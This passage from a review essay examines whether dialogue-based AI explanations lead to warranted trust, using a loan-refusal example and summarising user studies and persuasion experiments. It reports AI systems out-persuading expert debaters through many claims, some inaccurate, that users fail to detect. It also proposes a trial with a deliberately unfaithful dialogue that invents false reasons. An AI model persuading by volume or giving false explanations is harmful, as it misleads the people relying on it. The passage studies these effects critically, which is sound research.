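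In another of his examples, a model for predicting pneumonia risk rated patients with asthma as low-risk. The rating was accurate for the data, but doctors had assumed that the model compared patients who received the same care, when the care differed with the patient's background. A doctor who relied on the rating could have sent home someone who needed treatment. Asking why asthma lowered the risk might have revealed this problem, which the accuracy statistics did not show.

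A system's good record in one place may also be weak evidence of how well it will do in another. Durán notes that IBM's Watson for Oncology, which recommended cancer treatments, did well in the United States, but in South Korea and Denmark only a fraction of its outputs matched the local doctors' best judgement. A good record also doesn't show that a system is right about an unusual case, such as the vegan patient with thalassemia. Even if 99% of missed-payment reports name the right person, the lender probably doesn't know how often they are right about people with a tenancy agreement like the applicant's. According to *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, even a defence of computational reliabilism in medicine warns doctors not to follow a reliable system's recommendations blindly.

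The loan officer should therefore start with the track record and use dialogue to cover what the record leaves out, mainly the facts of the case in front of her.

### When a flawed system can win the argument

The calculation about five challenges also assumed that a flawed system would struggle to answer them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) gives reason to doubt this. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 text conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted with an AI system or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The median conversation lasted 14 minutes. A control group chatted with an AI system about a non-political topic.

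The human debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. The table shows the shift in opinion, in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Human persuaders | Shift they achieved | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
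| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with the control group, the AI system raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and professional canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence.

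The AI systems seem to have won by saying more. Their replies averaged 294 words, compared with 54 for the debaters, and they made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When limited to human length and speed, they made about 12 claims and did no better than the coached debaters. Across groups of persuaders, the number of claims predicted the shift in opinion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also bad at noticing falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were inaccurate.

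The researchers had told the AI systems in these conversations to persuade people, not to explain decisions. Because a policy position has no agreed right answer, the experiments can't show how often a system persuades people of a wrong one. The participants also had no file to check, whereas the loan applicant knows where she has lived and can spot an error about it. Among people the researchers surveyed again 5 to 10 months later, the effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, but that would be too late for an applicant who had dropped her appeal on the day of the conversation.

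The finding about inaccurate claims still weakens the argument from survival. Suppose a fluent but flawed system gives a convincing answer to each challenge 93% of the time instead of 60%. It then survives five challenges 70% of the time, and the user's confidence after hearing its answers should be only 53%, barely more than after a fixed explanation. Dialogue is useful evidence only when the user can recognize bad answers. A designer can help by limiting each reply to one claim and its source, so that the user has time to check it. But even at human speed, the AI systems were as persuasive as trained debaters.

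### The illusion of explanatory depth

People also tend to believe they understand how something works better than they do, which is called the illusion of explanatory depth. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) recounts Rozenblit and Keil's finding that people felt they understood things such as bicycles and zips, but their confidence fell sharply when they had to explain them in detail. Similarly, Chromik and colleagues found that users who had read explanations of an AI system felt they understood it but did poorly at predicting its decisions in new cases.

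*Principles of Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2021) warns that extra explanatory material can make a system feel more trustworthy without improving anyone's understanding or performance. Earlier research cited in *Adjust for Trust* (2025) found that people given long written explanations tend to believe plausible ones without checking their accuracy or logic. A dialogue can easily produce more text than a fixed explanation, all of it at the user's request, which might strengthen her feeling that she has examined the system thoroughly. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) suggests an illusion of understanding as a possible cause of the over-reliance it found in users of conversational systems, but the study didn't measure that illusion.

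An examination like the one in Bex and Walton's dialogue system can measure users' illusion of understanding. The tester asks users how well they understand the AI system, has them predict its decisions in new cases, and then asks them to rate their understanding again. The examination may also reduce the illusion, since having to explain did so in the original experiments.

### Measuring reliance

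Prediction tests whether users understand a system, but a loan officer also has to decide when to follow it. Researchers usually study this by having participants make a decision alone, see the system's advice and then make a final decision. When the advice matches a participant's first decision, researchers learn little, because the participant may have ignored the advice. *Explain To Decide* (2023) makes this criticism of studies that only count how often people follow correct advice and reject incorrect advice.

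Two measures avoid the problem by using only cases where the participant and the system disagree and one of them is right. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives formulas for both.

- Relative AI reliance: of the cases where the user was wrong and the advice was right, the share in which she switched to the advice.
- Relative self-reliance: of the cases where the user was right and the advice was wrong, the share in which she kept her own answer.

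Relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance both matter, since a user who always follows the system scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. In a hypothetical example, loan officers making yes-or-no decisions disagree with the system in 30 cases without dialogue and 30 with it.

| | Without dialogue | With dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| Officer wrong, advice right: switched | 12 of 20 (60%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |
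| Officer right, advice wrong: kept own answer | 3 of 10 (30%) | 1 of 10 (10%) |
| Correct final decisions | 15 of 30 | 19 of 30 |

With dialogue, officers accepted 90% of the right advice and 90% of the wrong advice, so they were following the system more often without telling the two apart. A lender looking only at the last row would miss this and conclude that dialogue helps officers make better decisions. An officer who always followed the system would have got 20 decisions right, one more than the officers who questioned it.

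At these rates of switching, dialogue raises accuracy only if the system is right in more than 40% of disagreements. If it had been right in only 10 of the 30, there would have been 12 correct decisions without dialogue and 11 with it. Dialogue corrected six decisions and spoiled two, so even with the higher accuracy it would do net harm if spoiling a good decision did more than three times as much harm as correcting a poor one did good.

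Real results can show the same trade-off. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples raised relative AI reliance and lowered relative self-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) says that research on whether such measures are valid across different fields remains limited. The two measures also don't show why someone switched, so an officer who follows correct advice because the system sounds confident counts the same as one who found a good reason in its answers.

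### A trial that could show warrant

To find out why people switch, researchers have to change the system behind the conversation, as Jacovi and colleagues propose. No trial has used the following design.

Loan officers judge 30 invented applications with known right answers. A sound model checks whether each entry in a file belongs to the applicant and gives correct advice on all 30. A flawed model matches entries by name alone and gives wrong advice on 10, either because it counts a stranger's missed payment or because it overlooks one under the applicant's former name. Each file contains clues, such as an old address, that let some officers find the right answer on their own.

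The officers work in five separate groups:

- sound model with a fixed explanation
- flawed model with a fixed explanation
- sound model with a faithful dialogue
- flawed model with a faithful dialogue
- flawed model with a fluent but unfaithful dialogue

When an officer asks how the flawed model linked a missed payment to the applicant, the reply in the faithful dialogue is that the model matched only her name. In the unfaithful dialogue, the reply is that the phone company confirmed her identity. The fixed explanations also include how the model matched each entry. Otherwise, the trial would only compare people who had that information with people who didn't.

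All the systems should use the same interface and an equally confident tone. Officers shouldn't learn the right answers until the end, because otherwise they would judge the system by its record. They should gain money for correct decisions and lose it for wrong ones, so they have something at risk. The trial should record what they do as well as how much they say they trust the system. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) found only a moderate correlation (0.425) between people's stated trust and their tendency to follow the advice.

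The most informative cases are the 10 applications on which the models give opposite advice. Officers who disagree with the sound model on these applications are wrong, so the share who switch to its advice is relative AI reliance. Officers who disagree with the flawed model are right, so each switch to its advice lowers relative self-reliance. The table shows how often officers might switch in three possible outcomes.

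| Group | Officers see through false answers | Officers need faithful answers | Officers respond to the conversation itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound model, fixed explanation | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Flawed model, fixed explanation | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sound model, faithful dialogue | 80% | 80% | 85% |
| Flawed model, faithful dialogue | 25% | 25% | 80% |
| Flawed model, unfaithful dialogue | 25% | 80% | 85% |

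Replacing the sound model with the flawed one lowers switching by 10 points when officers receive fixed explanations. In the first two outcomes, it lowers switching by 55 points when officers can hold a faithful dialogue. Their trust then depends much more on whether the model is sound than it did with fixed explanations, which is the pattern that would show the trust is warranted. If the fixed explanations had produced an equally large fall, the information would explain the effect and the dialogue would have added nothing.

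Officers' responses to the unfaithful dialogue distinguish those two outcomes. If they reject its advice too, they can detect false answers themselves, and the dialogue protects them even from a dishonest lender. If they accept it, dialogue supports warranted trust only when someone else has tested that the answers are faithful. Acceptance seems more likely, because an officer can't see how a phone company identified its customer, and the persuasion experiments suggest that people are poor at spotting false claims. In the last outcome, officers follow both models at almost the same rate, so the conversation is causing their trust. A general fall in switching wouldn't show that their trust is warranted either, since officers who distrust every system will also resist the flawed one.

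Loan applicants need a separate version of the test because they are deciding whether to maintain an objection, not whether to take advice. Each participant would receive a credit file with a disputed entry and some evidence about it, such as a tenancy agreement or a signed contract. Half the objections would be sound and half groundless. A dialogue that deserves trust should lead people to drop groundless objections and keep sound ones. If participants drop sound objections just as often as groundless ones, the dialogue discourages appeals regardless of their merit.

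## What experiments with users have found

The experiments so far are simpler than these two designs. In most of them, users could question a system but couldn't make it reconsider its answer. The results seem to conflict. People who could question the system became worse at resisting its mistakes in one experiment and better in another. Other experiments found improved understanding or no difference. Much of the conflict comes from differences in what the experiments compared.

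### Questioning a loan adviser

The experiment closest to the loan example is by He and colleagues, who had 306 people judge ten loan applications each. Each application listed 11 facts, such as the applicant's income and the size of the loan. Participants first decided on their own whether the applicant was creditworthy, then saw an AI system's advice and could change their answer. The advice was wrong for three of the ten applications.

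Each participant belonged to one of five groups:

- **Advice only:** no explanations.
- **Dashboard:** five kinds of explanation on separate tabs, including a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a tool for changing the applicant's details.
- **Scripted conversation:** the same explanations, which users requested by choosing questions from buttons and menus.
- **Evaluative conversation:** the scripted conversation, with prompts to compare the system's reasoning with the three facts the user had relied on most.
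- **Language-model agent:** the same explanations from an agent based on GPT-4, which accepted questions in the user's own words.

The table shows the averages for each group. Its first two columns of results are the measures of relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance.

| Group | Switched to right advice | Resisted wrong advice | Final accuracy | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | 35% | 57% | 62% | 22 minutes |
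| Dashboard | 50% | 29% | 65% | 34 minutes |
| Scripted conversation | 60% | 23% | 67% | 52 minutes |
| Evaluative conversation | 52% | 26% | 64% | 45 minutes |
| Language-model agent | 48% | 11% | 63% | 62 minutes |

All four groups that received explanations were significantly worse at resisting wrong advice than the group that received only advice. The scripted conversation was the only interface that made people significantly more likely to switch to right advice, and that result (p = 0.026) did not meet the stricter threshold of 0.0125 that He and colleagues also used. Accuracy didn't differ significantly between groups. Most of the advice was right, so the extra switches to right advice roughly offset the extra switches to wrong advice. Participants averaged 64.5% across all groups, less than the 70% they would have scored by always following the advice.

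Users of the language-model agent scored lowest on resisting wrong advice, although they spent almost three times as long on the study as people who received only advice. Their score was significantly lower than that of dashboard users, but not significantly different from that of people who used the scripted conversation. He and colleagues added the agent after registering their hypotheses, so this part of the study is exploratory. Each participant saw only three wrong recommendations, so individual scores for resisting them are rough.

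The paper's abstract is more favourable to conversation than its results are. It reports that conversation improved users' understanding and trust compared with the dashboard, but the hypothesis test found no significant difference in understanding between the dashboard and the two scripted versions, and no significant difference in trust either. People who used the language-model agent did significantly worse than the other three groups on the study's objective measure of understanding.

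That measure compared the three facts that participants said had most influenced their own decision with the facts that mattered most to the model, so someone who understood the model perfectly but disagreed with it would get a low score. But the agent's users agreed with the advice 89% of the time, as often as the scripted group did, while giving reasons further from the model's. They seem to have followed the advice without adopting, or perhaps without noticing, the reasoning behind it.

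Participants using the evaluative version still saw a recommendation, so it did not fully test Miller's evaluative AI. The result shows only that prompting people to compare their reasons with the system's did not offset the effect of having been told the answer.

### Learning to predict a model

*Measuring User Understanding in Dialogue-based XAI Systems* (Mindlin, Robrecht and colleagues, 2024) reports a clear benefit from letting people choose their questions. Participants had to learn how a model predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. They first guessed the model's output for several people using only common sense. They then studied examples with explanations and tried to predict the output when some details changed. Finally, they returned to the first set of people and predicted the model's output without help.

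During the learning stage, one group chose from a list of questions, such as which facts mattered most or what would happen if one of them changed. The other group received a written report that answered all the questions. The two groups began with similar scores, but the group that chose its questions did significantly better in the final test (p = 0.004). Based on the statistic Mindlin and colleagues report, a random member of that group would outscore a random member of the other group about 65% of the time, counting ties as half.

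The report contained everything that people who chose their own questions could have asked for, so they can't have done better just because they had more information available. They may have thought harder about what they wanted to know, or remembered short answers better than a long page.

The main doubt is about who was left out of the analysis. Mindlin and colleagues recruited 200 people but analysed only 107. They excluded people who failed attention checks or finished too quickly, and also those who justified their final answers by citing "work-life balance", an entry the researchers had added at random and presented as the least important. People may have cited that entry because they weren't paying attention, or because they had learned little from the explanations. If one format produced more of these people, removing them would distort the comparison.

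The people who improved most asked more questions than those who improved least. They typically began by asking which facts mattered most, then asked what would happen if one of them changed. Yet both groups rated the answers about changing one fact as the least useful. A designer who relied on these ratings might have removed the questions that the best learners used most. However, each group had only 15 people, and keenness may explain why some participants both asked more questions and learned more.

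Choosing questions made no significant difference to people's confidence, how well they thought they understood the model, or their predictions during the learning stage. The task may also affect the results. In a trial run with 80 computer science students, Mindlin and colleagues used medical data about diabetes, and the students struggled with unfamiliar terms and numerical thresholds. Some guessed or searched online. The researchers therefore switched to data about income, which most people can reason about.

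### Finding a model's mistakes

*Can Conversational XAI Improve User Performance?* (Kruschel, Rosenberger and colleagues, 2026) tested whether conversation helps people find a model's mistakes. The 42 participants predicted how many bikes people would rent in a given hour, using facts such as the temperature, wind speed and time of day. The researchers had deliberately trained the model on too little data, so it made some visible errors, such as predicting more rentals in high winds.

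All participants saw graphs of how each fact affected the model's prediction. One group could also question an assistant based on a language model, while the other could consult a written set of questions and answers. Participants practised on 16 cases, half of which the model predicted badly, and learned the true number of rentals after each one. They then made predictions for new cases without the assistant or the written answers, and took a test on how the prediction model worked and where it failed.

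| Measure | Conversation | Written answers | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in predicted rentals | 100.7 | 97.9 | 120.6 for the model alone |
| Questions about how the model works | 50% right | 47% right | 20% by guessing |
| Questions about where the model fails | 34% right | 31% right | 17% by guessing |

None of the differences between the two groups was significant. Both groups made better predictions than the model, but this may have been due to the graphs, the feedback and their own knowledge of cycling in bad weather. The study had no comparison group without the assistant or the written answers, so it can't show whether either one helped.

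Kruschel and colleagues present this as a pilot, and 42 people are too few to rule out a useful effect. If the two groups were about equal in size, the study had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, which many researchers would call a medium-sized effect. An estimate from so few people could also easily be far from the true difference. Kruschel and colleagues are therefore too confident when they say they wouldn't expect a much larger sample to change the result substantially because the difference they observed was small.

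Participants also made only modest use of the assistant, which limited how much it could help them. The pilot's model was easy to read from its graphs, so the assistant may have had little left to explain. For the full study, Kruschel and colleagues plan to encourage more use of the assistant, add a group without assistance, include a model that users can't inspect directly, and make errors less frequent.

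### Arguing with a system that is right

*Dialectical Reconciliation via Structured Argumentative Dialogues* (Vasileiou, Kumar and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which some participants could raise objections as well as ask questions. Participants had to work out why a home robot, Roomie, was offline even though its app showed it as connected. Of the 97 people who completed the study, 49 received a single explanation, which a program chose based on what the researchers assumed these participants knew. The other 48 could choose from four prewritten objections, and the robot answered each one they raised. Everyone then took a quiz of four multiple-choice questions.

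The people who argued got 2.60 questions right on average, while those with the single explanation got 0.30. Guessing would have produced an average of 1, so the lower score suggests that people with the single explanation lacked the facts needed for the quiz and found the wrong answers more plausible. For example, one question was why a light was flashing next to the robot's internet port. The right answer was a low battery, but participants had learned from the introduction that the light suggested the port was in use, which was one of the wrong answers.

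Vasileiou and colleagues suggest that the single-explanation group may have scored poorly because its members couldn't ask follow-up questions and received only the information the robot assumed they needed. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of arguing from that of getting more information. A fairer comparison would have given the single-explanation group all of the robot's replies in a written report, as Mindlin and colleagues did.

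The 37 people who raised more than one objection scored 3.02 on the quiz, while the 11 who stopped after one scored 1.18. Argument may have deepened their understanding, but two simpler explanations also fit the result. Each reply may have revealed another quiz answer, or people who were more interested may have raised more objections.

The robot was right throughout, so no user could win the argument. Vasileiou and colleagues intend the dialogue to help users see a decision from the system's point of view, even if they still disagree with it. They prove that every completed dialogue succeeds in this sense, because the robot's arguments always contain enough to derive its conclusion. The proof would also hold for a robot whose premises were false. A lender could use the same method to help an applicant see that it refused her because of a missed payment, and the dialogue would count as a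 success even if someone else had missed the payment.

### Adding arguments from outside the model

*Enhancing Model Transparency* (Feustel, Rach and colleagues, 2024) included a faulty model. The dialogue system in the study explained predictions about credit applications and about who survived the sinking of the Titanic. On request, it could add arguments from outside the model's data. For example, if a user asked why sex mattered so much to survival, it could reply that women had priority for the lifeboats.

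Each of the 32 participants had two conversations, one with these arguments available and one without. Half used a normal model, and the other half used one trained on reversed answers, so it tended to predict that survivors had died and that good borrowers were bad ones. If outside knowledge helps people judge a model, it should make the reversed model look worse.

Participants asked for the arguments in only 14 of the 32 conversations that offered them. When they did, they rated the reversed model's decisions as more plausible, at 3.40 out of 5 compared with 2.44 in the other conversations. The normal model's rating also rose, from 3.65 to 4.00. Neither difference was significant, and only five conversations with the reversed model included the arguments. According to the abstract, users tended to evaluate the model more effectively with this knowledge, but these ratings don't support that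 and, if anything, suggest that good arguments make any model's decisions seem more plausible.

One of the paper's sample dialogues shows how this might happen. A user asks why a high credit amount increases the chance of acceptance. The system replies that larger loans can be riskier for lenders, so they have to check the borrower's finances more strictly. That is a reason to expect a high credit amount to reduce the chance of acceptance. An alert user would take the reply as a sign that something was wrong with the model, but a less attentive one might accept it because it sounds sensible.

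Feustel and colleagues also suspect that their questions measured people's impression of the whole system rather than their opinion of the model's predictions. If so, a pleasant conversation could have raised the ratings of a bad model. In a third of the conversations, users changed at least two details to see how the prediction would change. This may expose a reversed model more reliably than asking it for reasons.

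### Objections that can change the advice

*Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with Deliberative AI, a system that let users object in their own words and could change its advice in response. Participants predicted whether a US university would admit a graduate applicant. Ma and colleagues analysed results from 153 people, who each judged four applicants. One group decided alone, another saw the advice with a standard feature attribution, and a third used Deliberative AI.

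The third group first stated how much each fact about the applicant, such as grades or recommendation letters, should raise or lower the chance of admission. The system then showed its own figures and prompted users to discuss the differences. A language model handled the conversation, while a separate model trained on admissions data supplied the predictions and evidence.

After an objection, the system calculated a new figure for the fact under discussion:

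new figure = [(1 − U) × system's figure + S × user's figure] ÷ (1 − U + S)

U is the system's uncertainty and S is the strength of the user's argument, both from 0 to 1. The language model set S by scoring the argument on nine criteria, including relevance, evidence and logic.

Suppose the system calculates that an applicant's grades raise the chance of admission by 13 points, and the user thinks they lower it by 5. If U is 0.2 and the user's argument scores 0.8, the two figures get equal weight and the system's estimate drops to +4. A weaker argument, scoring 0.2, would lower it only to +9.4.

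A user could exploit this formula by exaggerating. If she gave the same argument, with the same score of 0.8, but claimed that the grades lowered the chance by 50 points, the system would move to −18.5. This mattered little in the experiment, because participants had nothing to gain from misleading the system and made the final decision themselves. A loan applicant arguing with a lender would have an obvious reason to exaggerate.

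Two groups received advice. The researchers chose difficult cases on which the advice was right only about half the time.

| Measure | Deliberative AI | Standard explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Correct final decisions | 59.8% | 52.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 47% | 65% |
| Rejected right advice | 32% | 29% |
| Switched to the advice after disagreeing | 23% | 51% |

The differences in accuracy, following wrong advice and switching were significant, but the difference in rejecting right advice was not. This suggests that people didn't avoid bad advice just by ignoring everything the system said. Among these studies, this is the most encouraging result for critical dialogue. But people using Deliberative AI did not do significantly better than people who decided alone, so a lender might question paying for it.

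The study does not show that the objections caused the improvement. Deliberative AI also made people state a view on every fact, drew attention to disagreements, and supplied statistics on request, and any of these might have caused it instead. The "right" answers came from an artificial dataset, so agreement with them only approximately measures good judgement about real applicants.

### Other recent trials

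*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (2025) found that people were better at checking a language model's reasoning, and at locating the step that had gone wrong, when they could explore the reasoning interactively than when they read it as ordinary text. This is plausibly because checking reasoning step by step lets people find errors in the explanation itself. Participants inspected the reasoning but did not argue with the model, so the study tested something narrower than explanation through dialogue and argument.

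In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), eight physicians assessed explanations for ten real patients with epileptic seizures, fainting or psychogenic seizures (which resemble epilepsy but have a different cause). The physicians gave their own diagnosis and reasons before seeing three explanations in the form of arguments, which they could not debate.

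In *Does Your AI Agent Get You?* (2025), 200 people argued with an assistant for up to five rounds about whether an invented venue would suit a company event. After each of the assistant's arguments, they rated their confidence in it and chose one of three prewritten replies. The purpose was to estimate each person's beliefs from the arguments they made. A system could use such estimates to avoid treating a disputed claim as settled, but accurate estimates don't show that arguing improves people's decisions.

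### Why the results disagree

The following table compares the six main experiments.

| Study | What users could do | Was the system ever wrong? | Could an objection change its answer? | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Ask questions | Yes, in three of ten cases | No | Less resistance to wrong advice than with advice only |
| Mindlin and colleagues | Choose questions from a list | Not relevant to the task | No | Better predictions of the model than with a full report |
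| Kruschel and colleagues | Ask questions freely | Yes, by design | No | No significant difference from written answers |
| Vasileiou and colleagues | Choose prewritten objections | No | No | Higher quiz scores than with a single explanation |
| Feustel and colleagues | Ask for explanations and outside arguments | Yes, for half of the participants | No | No significant difference in ratings |
| Ma and colleagues | Object in their own words | Yes, in about half of the cases | Yes | More accurate than with a standard explanation, but not significantly more than people alone |

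The sharpest conflict is between He and colleagues, whose users became worse at resisting wrong advice, and Ma and colleagues, whose users became better at it. But He and colleagues compared conversation with unexplained advice, while Ma and colleagues compared deliberation with advice that had a standard explanation. Both could be right if explanations make people follow advice too readily and deliberation partly corrects this.

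The rates of switching fit this account. In the loan experiment, people who initially disagreed with the advice switched to it 31% of the time without explanations and 57% or 58% of the time with them. In the admissions experiment, they switched 51% of the time with a standard explanation and 23% of the time after deliberation. The tasks were too different for a strict comparison. Ma and colleagues also had no group that received only advice, so their results don't show that deliberation is better than leaving out the explanation.

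Which design looks best also depends on how accurate the advice is, because following advice less often helps when half of it is wrong but hurts when nearly all of it is right. The next table takes the rates at which Ma and colleagues' participants followed wrong advice and rejected right advice, and applies them to systems of different accuracy.

| Share of advice that is right | Correct decisions with deliberation | Correct decisions with a standard explanation |
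|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.5% | 53.0% |
| 70% | 63.5% | 60.2% |
| 80% | 65.0% | 63.8% |
| 90% | 66.5% | 67.4% |

The advantage of deliberation almost disappears when the model is 80% accurate, as it was on ordinary cases, and reverses above about 86%. This calculation is rough, because people would probably behave differently with easier cases and a more accurate model. But a lender whose model is usually right shouldn't expect the gain that Ma and colleagues found with difficult cases, and should test deliberation on its own mix of applications.

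Mindlin and colleagues' positive result is compatible with He and colleagues' negative one because understanding a model and using its advice well are different skills. Mindlin and colleagues counted an answer as right if it matched the model's, even if the model was mistaken. A person could become very good at matching the model's answers and still follow its wrong advice. The TalkToModel user study described earlier also measured how well people knew the model's behavior.

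How much dialogue helps seems to depend on what it is compared with. Vasileiou and colleagues found a very large benefit over one short explanation, and Mindlin and colleagues found a smaller one over a complete report. Kruschel and colleagues found none over written answers to common questions. Some of the benefit of dialogue may therefore come from giving people the information they need, which a well-written page can sometimes do more easily. This evidence is only suggestive, because the three studies used different tasks and measures, and the last was very small.

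The content of the conversation may also matter. Xuan and colleagues' chatbot, which pointed out what an explanation could not show, made people much better at recognising when they couldn't answer a question. The language-model agent in the loan experiment explained the advice fluently, and its users were the least likely to resist wrong advice. Ma and colleagues' system pointed out disagreements and asked users for their reasons. Conversations that direct attention to gaps and disagreements seem more promising than those that only make explanations easier to get, although no experiment here compared the two directly.

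### Claims that still need a trial

None of these experiments isolates the effect of being able to object. A trial could do this by giving two groups the same facts, explanations and advice, and letting only one group dispute them. *ArgLLM-App* (Dejl, Gorur and Toni, 2026) describes a public website where users can contest the arguments produced by Argumentative LLMs, the method described earlier. Researchers could compare this site with a version that shows the same arguments but doesn't accept changes.

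A third version should accept objections but ignore them when calculating the answer, because people may feel heard and trust the system more even when their objections have no effect. If satisfaction rose equally in both versions that accept objections, a lender couldn't use the increase as evidence that its appeals work.

It is also unclear whether systems that change their answers do so for the right reasons. Ma and colleagues' formula moves the system towards the user whenever her argument scores above zero, even if she is wrong. Testing this would require giving a system sound and groundless objections of similar length and fluency, and counting how often each kind changes its answer. The correction of cancer treatment recommendations described earlier doesn't settle the question, because the researchers already knew the right answers.

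The participants in these experiments were also judging other people's applications, invented situations or general predictions, not challenging decisions about their own lives. A refused applicant has more at stake and may know facts that aren't on file, so she might resist a false explanation better than someone paid to judge ten strangers. She might equally be too anxious or too short of time to argue. In most of these studies, an applicant who gave up a correct objection after a persuasive conversation would appear to have understood the explanation.
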